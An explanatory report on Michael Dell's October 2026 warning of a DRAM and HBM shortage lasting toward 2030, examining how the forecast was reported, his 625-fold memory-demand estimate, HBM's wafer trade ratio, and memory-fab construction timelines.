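# Michael Dell's October 2026 warning of a memory-chip shortage lasting to 2030

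## What Michael Dell said, and the terms needed to follow it

In October 2026 Michael Dell, the founder, chairman and chief executive of Dell Technologies, told the Wall Street Journal that the worldwide shortage of memory chips was far from over. He expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, and he saw no large addition to factory capacity before 2029 or 2030. The warning concerned DRAM, the working memory of computers and servers, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked form of DRAM that sits beside AI processors. Dell Technologies sells personal computers, servers and storage systems, and has annual sales of about $113.5 billion. It buys its memory chips from other companies, so Michael Dell speaks as a very large customer who knows more about what suppliers will promise him than about what happens in their factories.

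The evidence for what he said in October is secondary. Other outlets paraphrased the interview in several languages between 19 and 21 October. The fullest account is *戴尔CEO预警：2027年内存短缺情况将进一步恶化* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome). It is a reporter's Chinese rendering of Dell's English, so its exact wording is weak evidence of his. The record of his May and September 2026 remarks is better because an American trade magazine quoted him directly.

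### Memory chips, and how the trade counts them

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data and programs a computer is using. It stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and its contents are lost when the power goes off. NAND flash, which solid-state drives use to store files, keeps its contents without power. People in the industry often use "memory" to mean both, but Dell's October warning, as reported, was about DRAM and HBM.

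HBM uses ordinary DRAM technology, but manufacturers stack several DRAM chips, connect them vertically and place the stack next to an accelerator, a chip (usually a graphics processor, or GPU) that does the heavy arithmetic of AI. Data travels a very short distance over a very wide connection, which keeps the accelerator from sitting idle. An AI server is built around accelerators, while a traditional server runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) and needs no HBM. AI servers also need conventional DRAM for the CPUs that work alongside the accelerators, and drives for storage. Deloitte lists HBM, high-capacity DRAM and solid-state drives among the memory products that AI data centres require.

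All these chips start as wafers, thin discs of silicon on which a manufacturer builds many chips at once before cutting them apart. The factory that does this is called a fab, and its capacity is usually measured in wafers per month. HBM and conventional DRAM both come from DRAM wafers, so a company that assigns more wafers to HBM has fewer left for PCs and traditional servers. A bit of HBM also takes up more wafer area than a bit of conventional DRAM. The trade ratio is the number of bits of conventional DRAM a manufacturer gives up to make one bit of HBM.

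Memory chips are sold at contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with a manufacturer for a set period, and at spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery and which can change from day to day. A long-term supply agreement goes further than an ordinary contract by committing both sides to volumes, and sometimes to prices, for a year or more. IT之家 reported that memory prices had risen nearly 500% over the preceding twelve months, but it did not specify which price. The increase can be very different for a hobbyist buying two memory modules and a company buying them by the million.

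Backlog is the value of orders that a company has accepted but not yet delivered and counted as revenue. Because new orders raise it and deliveries lower it, a growing backlog can come from strong demand, slow deliveries or both. The total alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

Dell reports its business in two main divisions. The Infrastructure Solutions Group (ISG) sells servers, networking and storage, and the Client Solutions Group (CSG) sells PCs. Dell's fiscal 2027 runs from the end of January 2026 to the end of January 2027, so most of it falls in calendar 2026. Its third quarter ended in late October 2026, and Dell published the results on 24 November (杨, 2026, *戴尔：AI服务器积压订单突破1320亿美元*). When Dell's executives forecast a worse shortage "in 2027", they mean the calendar year, which starts about a month before fiscal 2027 ends.

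### The claims in the October interview

Dell said that AI data centres would go on absorbing the available DRAM and HBM, and that supply would be worse in 2027 than in 2026. The accounts of the interview give no figure for how much worse, such as a percentage of unmet orders or an expected price. At the end of 2027, one could therefore check whether supply had worsened, but not whether it had worsened by as much as he expected.

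He also said that Dell had plenty of orders. The company held a record backlog of roughly $95 billion in AI servers, and memory limited delivery. According to IT之家, accelerators need large amounts of HBM, while the servers around them still depend on conventional DRAM. HardverFokusz's *Dell* (2026), a Hungarian report that drew on the German site Hardwareluxx, added that too little of either delays the finished system.

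This second claim requires more trust than the first. A backlog of that size is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence that memory in particular is causing the wait, because an AI server also needs accelerators and a customer with a building and electricity ready for it. Dell is in a position to know which part is missing, but outsiders mostly are not.

Dell also said that a new memory-chip factory, or fab, takes around four years to build, so he expected significant new capacity only in 2029 or 2030. That forecast also depends on when construction starts, which the reports leave out. Fabs ready in 2029 or 2030 would have been started in 2025 or 2026, when the shortage took hold. A fab started in the week of the interview would be ready in late 2030. One started in 2024 would be ready in 2028, and Dell gave no reported reason to exclude such fabs. His forecast holds only if the projects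 already under way before the shortage are too small or too few to add significant capacity, and in these accounts he did not discuss individual projects.

"Significant" new capacity could mean a finished building, the first wafers, or a plant running at full output, and each stage comes months or longer after the last. IT之家 reports that Dell expects notable additional capacity to appear in 2029 or 2030, while HardverFokusz reports that new fabs may reach full capacity only then. HardverFokusz's Hungarian wording allows for useful output some time earlier, so a buyer planning purchases for 2028 would want to know which Dell meant.

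### How a date for factories became a date for the crisis

The best-known version of the warning turns Michael Dell's forecast about new factories into one about the end of the shortage. TechRadar's *Chinese chipmaker could hugely ramp up RAM production in 2028*, published on 19 October and mainly about the Chinese memory maker CXMT, also carried a headline in which Dell's chief executive warned that the crisis "could last until 2030". The summary beneath it changed this possibility to a probability, with him warning that the crisis was "likely to persist to 2030".

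Other outlets summarized the interview differently. PurePC's *Kryzys na rynku pamięci może się jeszcze pogłębić* (2026), from Poland, reported that the problems might last four more years. Counted from October 2026, that runs to 2030, but four years is also the time it takes to build a fab, and the two figures are easy to confuse. HardverFokusz put a severe shortage "until 2027" in its headline, though its text described constraints lasting for years. Someone who read only the headlines that week could have come away with end dates three years apart, both attributed to Dell.

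Two outlets ran headlines about the shortage worsening in 2027 without giving a year for its end. Gerke's *Dell warnt vor verschärfter Speicherkrise* said that DRAM and HBM would become even scarcer in 2027, and Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Pénurie de mémoire* (2026) said that Dell, too, expected 2027 to be worse than 2026.

"No large relief from new factories before 2029 or 2030" does not imply "the shortage lasts until 2030", because a shortage also depends on demand. It exists when buyers want more chips than manufacturers can supply at prices the buyers had planned on, and it ends when supply catches up or demand falls back. Dell's date concerns supply. If spending on AI data centres dropped sharply in 2028, memory could become plentiful before any new fab opened. If demand kept climbing, it could immediately absorb the output of the fabs that open in 2029, and the shortage could run well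 past 2030. Predicting that the shortage will last until 2030 therefore requires assuming that demand will stay strong enough to keep the market short until then, but not so strong that it absorbs the new capacity too.

Unlike Dell, Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of the South Korean memory maker SK hynix, explicitly forecast a shortage to 2030. Roach (2026), in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, reported in July that Kwak called 2027 the worst year and expected the crunch to last at least until the turn of the decade. IT之家 placed that forecast directly after Dell's, together with one from the American memory maker Micron. Swain (2026), in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*, reported that Micron expects the market to tighten through 2028. All three executives expect a harder 2027, but they made different claims about the end of the decade,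 and only Kwak's was about how long the shortage itself would last.

Reporters added material that is not part of Dell's warning. The comments on PC prices in IT之家's article are the site's own, including its expectation of further rounds of increases if 2027 turns out worse. *戴尔CEO迈克尔·戴尔称，内存短缺远未结束，约950亿美元AI服务器订单交付受限* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, repeated Dell's claims and also reported that the Barclays analyst Tim Long had lowered his rating of Dell's shares. Long was worried about a high valuation, rising memory costs and uncertain corporate spending on technology. These concerns relate to the share price and are not evidence for or against the forecast that the shortage will last to 2029 or 2030.

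### A year of lengthening forecasts

The October interview came almost a year into a series of such statements. In late November 2025, Dell was one of several companies warning investors of possible memory shortages in the coming year, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Firms From Dell to HP Warn of Memory Chip Squeeze* (2025). Some of its competitors were already stockpiling memory chips, including the Chinese PC maker Lenovo, which expected higher costs.

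Wallstreetcn's *Dell CEO* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Michael Dell expected supply to take years to catch up with demand from AI. He expected that demand to multiply 625-fold, and said customers were no longer deciding whether to buy, but when.

In May, during a question-and-answer session at Dell Technologies World, the company's annual conference, Dell said that without the rise of AI agents, supply and demand would probably have been better balanced "maybe in the second half of next year", meaning late 2027. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own and use much more computing than chatbots do. Now, he said, "it feels to us like it is getting pushed out a bit from there". He added that building a semiconductor factory "takes a long time". The quotations are from CRN's *Dell CEO Michael Dell*, a report on agents and the supply chain.

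Dell gave no new date in those sentences. CRN inferred that the crisis would last into 2028, which is a fair reading of "a bit" past the second half of 2027. The year 2030 also appears in that article, five months before headlines attributed it to Dell, but it comes from companies that sell or install his company's equipment. Patrick Shelley, chief technology officer of the reseller PKA Technologies, expected the crisis to extend into 2030, and Holland Barry of the IT services company DXC thought that was not unreasonable. Bob Venero, who runs another reseller, Future Tech Enterprise, said it would last until at least the first or second quarter of 2028, and possibly later if businesses adopted agents quickly.

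The May remark also shows how much the forecast depends on demand. Dell withdrew his rough date for the end of the shortage because customers wanted more computing than he had foreseen, while the time needed to build a fab had not changed. By the same reasoning, lower demand than he expected would bring the date forward.

On 9 September, at a Goldman Sachs technology conference, Michael Dell told the bank's analyst Katherine Murphy, "You just have a structural shortage probably worse in 2027 than in 2026." The October reports echo this wording. He argued that AI had gone from basic language models to reasoning models and then to agents in less time than it takes to build a semiconductor factory, so chipmakers that planned factories before those changes could not have allowed for them. He was speaking of semiconductors in general and gave no end date for the shortage.

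He also addressed the objection that some of the demand might not be real. In a shortage, customers sometimes place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the extras later, so total orders overstate what customers need. Dell said that the company watches for double ordering and unused equipment, and "we don't see that". His statement is useful evidence because the company deals with many of its customers directly, but a seller can miss a duplicate order placed with a rival.

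In the same conversation he said that the tighter the supply, the better Dell was likely to do against its competitors, as CRN's *Dell CEO Michael Dell* reported from the conference. He has decades-old relationships with the chip makers and can move parts between products. Customers who believe next year will be worse also have a reason to order now, and some resellers were telling them exactly that. The forecast may still be right, but Dell loses little by being too pessimistic, at least as long as customers can still afford to buy.

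Jeff Clarke, Dell's vice chairman and chief operating officer, gave the company's longest forecast. In September he told analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley that shortages of key components could last for more than five years if AI workloads kept growing. He was most worried about memory and hard disk drives, which store data on spinning magnetic discs. 李 reports in *戴尔高管：“代理AI”这次不一样，关键组件（主要是内存和HDD）短缺可能持续5年以上* that Clarke described the supply situation as "We're in neverland" and was by then running the company on the assumption that the shortage would last several years.

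Five years from September 2026 is September 2031, later than any date given in the October interview. Clarke's estimate assumes Dell's own projections for 2030, including 200 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity and an 87-fold rise in the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) that AI systems generate. Morgan Stanley's analysts pointed out that past shortages of such components usually lasted two to four quarters. Clarke answered that earlier booms came from customers replacing old machines, or buying early, in a market whose overall size hardly changed, whereas agents add work that no machine was doing before. Past shortages are a poor guide if he is right about that, but otherwise they are the best guide available, and five years is far too long.

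On the earnings call of 24 November, Clarke returned to the nearer-term forecast. He said that the gap between demand and supply was still widening and that he expected a larger imbalance in calendar 2027 than in 2026, as 杨 reported. His agreement with Michael Dell suggests that the company's view had not changed in the five weeks since the October interview, but it is not a second, independent estimate, because both executives work from the same order book and the same conversations with suppliers.

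Much of the October interview repeated Dell's earlier remarks. He had compared 2027 with 2026 in September, and in May he had already named the slow construction of chip factories as a difficulty. In October he added a date for relief on the supply side, 2029 or 2030, where he had earlier spoken of "years" or of a balance slipping beyond late 2027. He also applied the 2027 forecast to DRAM and HBM by name, after speaking in September of semiconductors in general, and tied it to a specific backlog of AI server orders. The date was the most widely repeated part of the interview, and its accuracy depends on the construction schedules of a few memory makers, which Dell doesn't control.

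## Why AI servers need so much memory

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the accelerators have to read them all each time they add a token to an answer. The weights are therefore stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as close to the processor as possible. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates the sizes for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 GB. A rack of 72 accelerators can read all 500 GB in just under a millisecond, and has to do so about once per token.

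HBM also holds the key-value (KV) cache, which stores the model's intermediate work on the conversation so far. Without it, the model would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. In Epoch's example, the cache for an 8,000-token conversation takes up 280 MB, which is small next to the weights. But all the users of a rack can share one copy of the weights, while each needs a separate cache that grows with the conversation. At 128,000 tokens, a length Epoch uses to represent AI agents, the cache would be about 4.5 GB per user. The caches for a thousand such users would take up nine times as much memory as the weights.

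Conventional DRAM is too slow to replace HBM in AI servers. NVIDIA, the largest maker of accelerators, builds its current systems from units of two GPUs and one CPU. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the HBM in each unit delivers 38.5 TB per second, while the link to the CPU's DRAM carries 1.8 TB per second.

The CPUs use that DRAM to run the operating system, take in requests and prepare data for the accelerators. The DRAM also holds data that doesn't fit in HBM. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) lists moving KV caches out of the GPU and keeping large datasets readily available among the DRAM's uses. When a user stops sending requests, the server can move the user's cache to DRAM and fetch it back later. If there is no room, it has to discard the cache and redo the computation.

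A shortage of either kind of memory can stop a delivery, but in different ways. Server makers receive HBM already attached to accelerators, so an HBM shortage leaves them with too few accelerators. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. It concluded that HBM and packaging were the main limits on AI chip output that year.

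Dell buys conventional DRAM itself, and a server full of accelerators cannot start without it. But NVIDIA lists the DRAM in its racks as a maximum, so a customer in a hurry might accept less, whereas nobody can remove HBM from a finished accelerator.

### How much goes into one rack

NVIDIA sells its largest systems as complete racks of 72 GPUs. The table compares the last three generations.

| Rack | HBM per GPU | HBM per rack | Conventional DRAM per rack |
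|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 186 GB | 13.4 TB | up to 17 TB |
| GB300 NVL72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | about 18 TB |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | up to 54 TB |

The Vera Rubin figures are NVIDIA's own, and the HBM figures for the older racks come from Epoch. The GB200's DRAM figure comes from PC Gamer's article *Dell's CEO reckons that the total memory demand from the entire AI market*. The GB300's is inferred from chuanli11's statement that Vera Rubin has three times as much. PC Gamer also calculated that a GB200 rack with all 144 drive slots filled could hold 547 TB of flash.

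Vera Rubin has the same amount of HBM as the GB300, though the HBM is more than twice as fast. All the added capacity is conventional DRAM, of a low-power type also used in laptops. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, 12 petabytes (12,000 terabytes) of HBM and up to 30 petabytes of this DRAM. Thirty petabytes would be enough for almost 1.9 million laptops with 16 GB each.

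### The 625-fold estimate

Michael Dell gave his 625-fold estimate at a Bank of America event on 7 April 2026. According to Wallstreetcn, he multiplied two 25-fold increases. He expected memory per accelerator to grow from 80 GB in NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 model, to about 2 TB by 2028. He also expected data centres to deploy about 25 times as many accelerators, partly because most of the 25 largest economies were pursuing their own AI projects.

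The 625-fold rise over six years works out to about 2.9-fold a year. The calculation starts in 2022, before ChatGPT's release set off the boom, although Wallstreetcn described the increase as "from current levels". Much of the rise had therefore already happened when he spoke.

The evidence for Dell's words is weak. Notebookcheck's *625 times higher* noted that there was no official transcript and that the information came from a post on X by the industry analyst Jukan Choe. PC Gamer labelled the central sentence a machine translation. Zuhair's *Dell CEO Says AI Memory Demand Will Explode To ‘Unimaginable Levels’* printed the same sentence as a direct quotation from Dell, which it probably isn't.

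Notebookcheck also reported that Reddit users were almost uniformly sceptical, many because Dell could gain from higher prices or a more dramatic story about the market. That possible gain is a reason to check the estimate, and both of its factors can be compared with public data.

### Is there an accelerator with 2 TB?

No published NVIDIA roadmap shows a single accelerator with 2 TB of HBM. The largest figure is 1 TB, for Rubin Ultra, which NVIDIA demonstrated in March 2026 and plans to release in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU*. That figure may change, as Wccftech has reported a reduction to 768 GB because the tallest memory stacks are difficult to make. Wccftech has separately reported that NVIDIA was going back from four processor dies per package to two.

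NVIDIA's 2028 design, Feynman, will use "next-generation HBM", which TrendForce (2025) took to mean HBM4E or HBM5. NVIDIA had not disclosed detailed specifications, but Feynman could conceivably reach 2 TB of memory.

PC Gamer suggested a more likely source for the number, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin "superchip". This unit of two GPUs and a CPU has 576 GB of HBM and up to 1.5 TB of conventional DRAM, or about 2 TB in all. If Dell meant this unit, he compared the HBM of one accelerator in 2022 with the HBM and DRAM of two accelerators and a CPU. The number may also come from the planned Rubin Ultra rack, which DatacenterDynamics reported in 2025 would have 365 TB of "fast memory", NVIDIA's term for HBM and CPU memory together. That is about 2.5 TB for each of the rack's 144 accelerators. This would compare one accelerator with one accelerator, but the 2022 figure would still leave out the DRAM around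 the H100.

PC Gamer replaced the 2 TB with 576 GB and calculated a 180-fold increase. That figure is still too high, because 576 GB is the combined memory of two GPUs. The next table keeps Dell's 25-fold growth in the number of accelerators and changes only the memory per accelerator.

| Memory per accelerator in 2028 | Multiple of 80 GB | Growth in total demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (Dell's estimate) | 25 | 625-fold |
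| 1 TB (Rubin Ultra as demonstrated) | 12.5 | about 310-fold |
| 768 GB (Rubin Ultra as reportedly reduced) | 9.6 | 240-fold |
| 576 GB (two Rubin GPUs counted as one) | 7.2 | 180-fold |
| 288 GB (one Rubin GPU) | 3.6 | 90-fold |

NVIDIA's announced products support a figure of at most about 310-fold for HBM alone. Even the lowest row, which assumes no improvement on a chip already in production in 2026, would mean demand more than doubling every year for six years.

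### Are there 25 times as many accelerators?

The number of accelerators is harder to check, partly because Dell's "deployment" could mean either the chips data centres buy in a year or all the chips they have running. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about 770,000 in 2022. Only about 5% were H100s, because that chip had barely gone on sale. Most were the older A100, but its common version also had 80 GB, so Dell's starting figure for memory still holds.

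Multiplying 770,000 by 25 gives about 19 million accelerators in 2028. NVIDIA sold about 3.3 million in the first nine months of 2025, an annual rate of 4.4 million. Reaching 19 million from that rate would take growth of more than 60% a year for three years. NVIDIA's unit sales tripled in 2024, but on these estimates the 2025 rate was only about 14% above the 2024 total. Each new chip has several times the computing power of an old one, so NVIDIA can sell far more computing power without selling many more chips.

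Shipments of Google's accelerator, the TPU, follow the same pattern. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts shipments through Google's partner Broadcom at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 780,000 in the group's earlier estimate for the same quarter of 2025. Over that year, the computing power of the TPUs shipped rose about two and a half times.

The result changes if "deployment" means all installed chips. *Weekly*, by chipbriefing, quotes a July 2026 New York Times article that cites Epoch for a total of about 20 million AI chips in data centres. That is already about 26 times NVIDIA's 2022 sales, two years ahead of Dell's date. The comparison overstates growth in Dell's favour, because the 2022 figure leaves out chips from earlier years and from most other designers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page, its data for companies other than NVIDIA and Google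 begin only in 2024. The installed total is also the wrong measure for a memory shortage, because memory makers have to supply the chips sold this year, and those in service already have their memory.

Combining the two factors partly avoids the problem of defining one accelerator. Multiplying Epoch's unit estimates by the HBM on each chip gives about 60 petabytes for NVIDIA in all of 2022 and about 240 petabytes in the third quarter of 2025 alone. Annualized, the 2025 figure is 16 times the 2022 total, which means growth of about 2.5-fold a year. To reach 625-fold by 2028, growth would have to increase to about 3.4-fold a year.

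Sales of computing power show little sign of such an acceleration. According to Epoch AI, they have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The group adds that any further slowing may be a lull between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not yet booked any sales of Rubin by July 2026. Tight supply could also be holding sales below demand. Dell's 625 is best read as an upper limit, perhaps several times too high for HBM, although he is right about the direction and growth is very fast by any of these measures.

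### Why agents need ordinary servers too

A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, but an agent given a programming task may read files, write code, run it, look at the error and try again dozens of times. Each round adds to the text the model has to keep in its context. NVIDIA estimates that agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications. Long, many-step agent work now dominates the traffic of commercial AI services, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026). Their benchmark for this work allows conversations of a million tokens, and over 95% of the KV cache lookups succeed, which means the system can reuse earlier work if it has stored it.

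An agent that is waiting for a program to finish doesn't use the accelerator, but its cache has to stay in memory until the agent resumes. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* therefore tracks whether the cached data for repeated text is read from HBM, read from the CPU's memory or computed again. The more agents a company runs at once, the more it gains from having plenty of conventional DRAM beside the accelerators.

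The programs that agents use, such as web browsers, databases and code tests, mostly run on CPUs, each with its own DRAM. NVIDIA now sells a rack without GPUs for this work, and Wccftech reported that it holds 256 of the company's Vera CPUs. If each CPU had the maximum 1.5 TB of DRAM, the rack would contain 384 TB, seven times as much as a Vera Rubin rack.

Jeff Clarke based his forecast of an 87-fold rise in tokens by 2030 on this kind of work, and said that agents would increase demand for CPU servers and storage as well as accelerators. However, 李 reported that shipments of traditional servers were still falling year on year. Clarke attributed this to consolidation, because one of Dell's newest servers can replace up to 13 machines from several generations back. He expected shipments to grow again, perhaps exponentially if the token forecast came true. Demand for DRAM need not fall with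 shipments, since a server that does the work of 13 older ones needs far more memory than any one of them did.

An 87-fold increase in tokens over five years is growth of about 2.4-fold a year, much slower than the recent rate of about tenfold a year that Epoch found both for Google and for all providers together. Memory would not have to grow 87-fold either, because Dell projects only a fivefold rise in total computing power over the same period. Most of the extra tokens would therefore have to come from chips and software that produce more tokens per unit of computing power.

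Epoch estimated in May that the world's capacity to generate tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year. If that continued, capacity would exceed Clarke's forecast well before 2030. But this growth depends on new accelerators, which need HBM, so a memory shortage could slow it.

### What could slow demand

Developers can shrink the KV cache. Kimi K2.6 already stores a compressed version, which requires about four times as much arithmetic in the part of the model that uses the cache but greatly reduces memory traffic. Storing the cached numbers with fewer digits or running a smaller model also saves space. Epoch expects scarce computing power to push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper models, but not necessarily towards worse results, because small models are improving quickly.

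The incentive to use less memory is growing. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% to 63% of large designers' spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. A technique that halved the memory needed per answer would now save more money than almost any other improvement to the hardware.

It is much less certain that compression would reduce total demand for memory, since cheaper answers also make new uses worthwhile. Shares in memory companies fell in spring 2026 after publicity around TurboQuant, a method of compressing the KV cache. Zuhair described a perception at the time that demand for memory would decline. Memory prices were still rising in October, so any savings from compression had not been large enough for supply to meet demand.

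## Why large new supply is not expected before 2029 or 2030

Memory makers are raising output every year. On its June 2026 earnings call, Micron said it expected the industry's DRAM shipments, counted in bits, to grow by a low- to mid-20s percentage in 2026. EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026) gives the company's forecast for 2027 and 2028 as growth in the low 20s percent each year. At 22% a year, the industry would ship about 50% more bits in 2028 than in 2026. That may not be enough, because the amount of HBM in the accelerators NVIDIA sells has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and HBM takes up a much larger share of factory capacity than of bits shipped.

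### How HBM takes wafers from conventional DRAM

HBM needs roughly three times the wafer area of DDR5, the current standard type of conventional DRAM, for the same capacity, according to Micron's latest estimate. Raghu Sreeramaneni, one of the company's HBM designers, gave the figure on 23 August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual chip-design conference. Asked whether newer parts narrow the gap, he said it was "definitely not getting better", according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. Micron had already given a trade ratio of 3 to 1 in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). In May, its head of operations put the ratio at "more than three", Otto (2026) reported in *Micron*.

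Micron says the ratio rises with each generation of HBM, but its published figure has barely changed. Sreeramaneni's figure compares DDR5 with HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, which Micron began shipping for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin in March. The ratio for HBM4 is therefore probably above three, though Micron gave no separate figure for it.

HBM needs the extra area because of its speed. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, blocks of memory cells that can work at the same time, while a DDR5 die has 32. Each bank needs its own wiring and power, and the die also needs room for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that join the layers of a stack. The wiring, power circuitry and vias store no data, but they let a single HBM3E die deliver 256 GB per second, compared with about 8 GB for a DDR5 die.

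Suppose a manufacturer has 100 wafers, each yielding one unit of conventional DRAM. If it moves 20 wafers to HBM at a trade ratio of 3 to 1, it gets 80 units of conventional DRAM and 20 ÷ 3 = 6.7 units of HBM. Conventional output falls by 20%, and total bits fall by about 13%. In general, moving a share *s* of the wafers at a trade ratio of *r* cuts total bits by *s* × (1 − 1/*r*).

| Wafers in all | Wafers for HBM | Trade ratio | Conventional DRAM | HBM | Total bits |
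|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | – | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 3 to 1 | 80 | 6.7 | 86.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 4 to 1 | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| 100 | 30 | 3 to 1 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 110 | 30 | 3 to 1 | 80 | 10 | 90 |

The second and last rows show that a new fab may not give PC makers any more memory. The manufacturer has increased its wafer output by 10% and used all the extra wafers for HBM, so it makes 50% more HBM but no more conventional DRAM.

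It is less clear that manufacturers still earn more from HBM. Tom's Hardware put its price per bit at about five times that of DDR5, which would bring in about 1.7 times as much revenue per wafer if a wafer yields a third as many bits of HBM. That price gap has probably narrowed since 2025, because Micron had settled the price of its entire 2026 HBM supply by that December, while contract prices for conventional DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and rose by about 60% more in the second. In the quarter that ended in May, Micron's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 83% in the division that sells HBM and 87% in the division that sells to phone and PC makers.

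According to 鲍's *美光电话会*, a Chinese report on Micron's September earnings call, the company has since agreed much higher HBM prices for 2027, which narrow the margin gap with conventional DRAM. By the time of the call, customers had signed for most of Micron's 2027 HBM, so it could not move many of those wafers back to conventional DRAM before 2028, even if conventional DRAM became more profitable again.

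### How long a fab takes

Michael Dell based his 2030 date on his statement that a memory fab takes about four years to build. The ranges below are rough, and builders overlap the stages where they can.

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Site and permits | A few months to several years |
| Shell and clean room | 18 to 30 months |
| Installing the tools | 6 to 12 months |
| Qualification | 3 to 9 months |
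| Rising to full output | 1 to 2 years |

The first stage varies most in length. A company needs land, environmental approval, water and a very large supply of electricity. SK hynix chose a site at Yongin, south of Seoul, in 2019 but did not start building its first fab there until February 2025. Micron announced its New York site in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026.

Builders then put up the shell and, inside it, the clean room, where the air is filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a wafer. Clean-room space is currently the scarce resource. In December 2025 Micron said lead times for it were lengthening in every region, and in June it listed a shortage of skilled construction workers, complicated permits and the need for more power infrastructure among the causes.

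The tools that go into the clean room include extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Micron recently signed a multiyear agreement with ASML to secure its supply, so it would not have to wait for machines once a clean room is finished.

Qualification is slow partly because each wafer spends around three months on the production line. Engineers run test wafers, find out why some chips fail, change the process and wait for the next batch. Customers also test the chips before they buy in volume. The manufacturer then adds tools and raises output step by step. Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, said in September that production from a new fab "gradually becomes more meaningful starting a few quarters after initial output", as Swain reported.

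Timelines for real projects vary around "four years", from less than two years to almost five. Micron held the groundbreaking ceremony for its first new Idaho fab, ID1, in September 2022 and expects the first wafers in mid-2027. Its New York fab should take about four years from groundbreaking to first supply. Micron expects to be faster with its second Idaho fab, ID2, starting construction in 2026 and producing the first wafers in late 2028. SK hynix's timeline was shorter still for M15X, a plant on its existing campus at Cheongju in South Korea. The company restarted the project in April 2024, opened the clean room in October 2025 and planned to put in the first wafers early in 2026, less than two years after the restart.

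Four years is therefore a fair estimate for building a fab on a new site, or for bringing any fab to full output. The fastest recent fab on a site that already had permits and power produced its first wafers in about half that time. Micron took an even quicker route in Taiwan by buying an existing fab at Tongluo in 2026. It expects meaningful shipments from there in mid-2027, but few such buildings are for sale.

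### What the 2023 slump did to today's capacity

With delays this long, companies would have needed to start building fabs around 2023 to ease the shortage in 2026. That was a bad time to invest because sales of PCs and phones had fallen after the pandemic, customers were using up their stocks, and memory prices had collapsed. Samsung's chip division alone lost almost 15 trillion won (more than $11 billion) in 2023.

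SK hynix announced in October 2022 that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Micron cut capital spending from about $12 billion in fiscal 2022 to about $7 billion in fiscal 2023. Samsung kept spending, but it said in April 2023 that it would reduce memory production, and early in 2024 it stopped work on P5, its next large fab at Pyeongtaek.

Two projects show how much time was lost. SK hynix originally planned to finish M15X in early 2025, but the clean room opened in October, more than half a year late. Samsung announced only in November 2025 that it would resume work on P5, aiming to begin operations in 2028. If Samsung had kept building at the same pace without a break, P5 might have been producing chips by late 2026.

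The cuts explain only part of the shortage. Without them, the companies would have built for the demand they foresaw in 2023, when hardly anyone was planning for AI agents, and some of the investment would have gone into NAND flash. They also had good reasons to cut, since a new fab that opens during a glut loses money from its first day. But the cuts left them with fewer unfinished fabs at the start of the AI boom than they would have had in a normal cycle, and finishing those would have been the quickest way to increase output.

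Spending is now rising. Micron planned to spend $18 billion in fiscal 2026, then raised that to $20 billion in December 2025 and to about $27 billion in June. It plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 alone, and more in the second half. According to 鲍, most of the increase will pay for new buildings. These should help supply around 2029 but will add almost nothing in 2027, because they can't produce chips until equipment is installed.

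Micron intends to spend more than $250 billion in the United States by 2035 and to make 40% of its DRAM there, Chen reported in July (*Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*, 2026).

### Which plants open when

The table below lists the main DRAM expansions. Micron's dates come from its December 2025 and June 2026 calls, and Samsung's and SK hynix's from company announcements between November 2025 and January 2026. The companies rarely give a date for full output, so the dates in the last column are estimates, made by adding one to two years to the date of first output.

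| Plant | First output | Full output (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | early 2026 | 2027 |
| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan (existing fab) | mid-2027 | mid-2028 to mid-2029 |
| Micron ID1, Idaho | mid-2027 | mid-2028 to mid-2029 |
| SK hynix Yongin, first clean room | during 2027 | 2028 to 2029 |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | 2028 | 2029 to 2030 |
| Micron ID2, Idaho | late 2028 | late 2029 to late 2030 |
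| Micron New York, first fab | 2030 | 2031 to 2032 |

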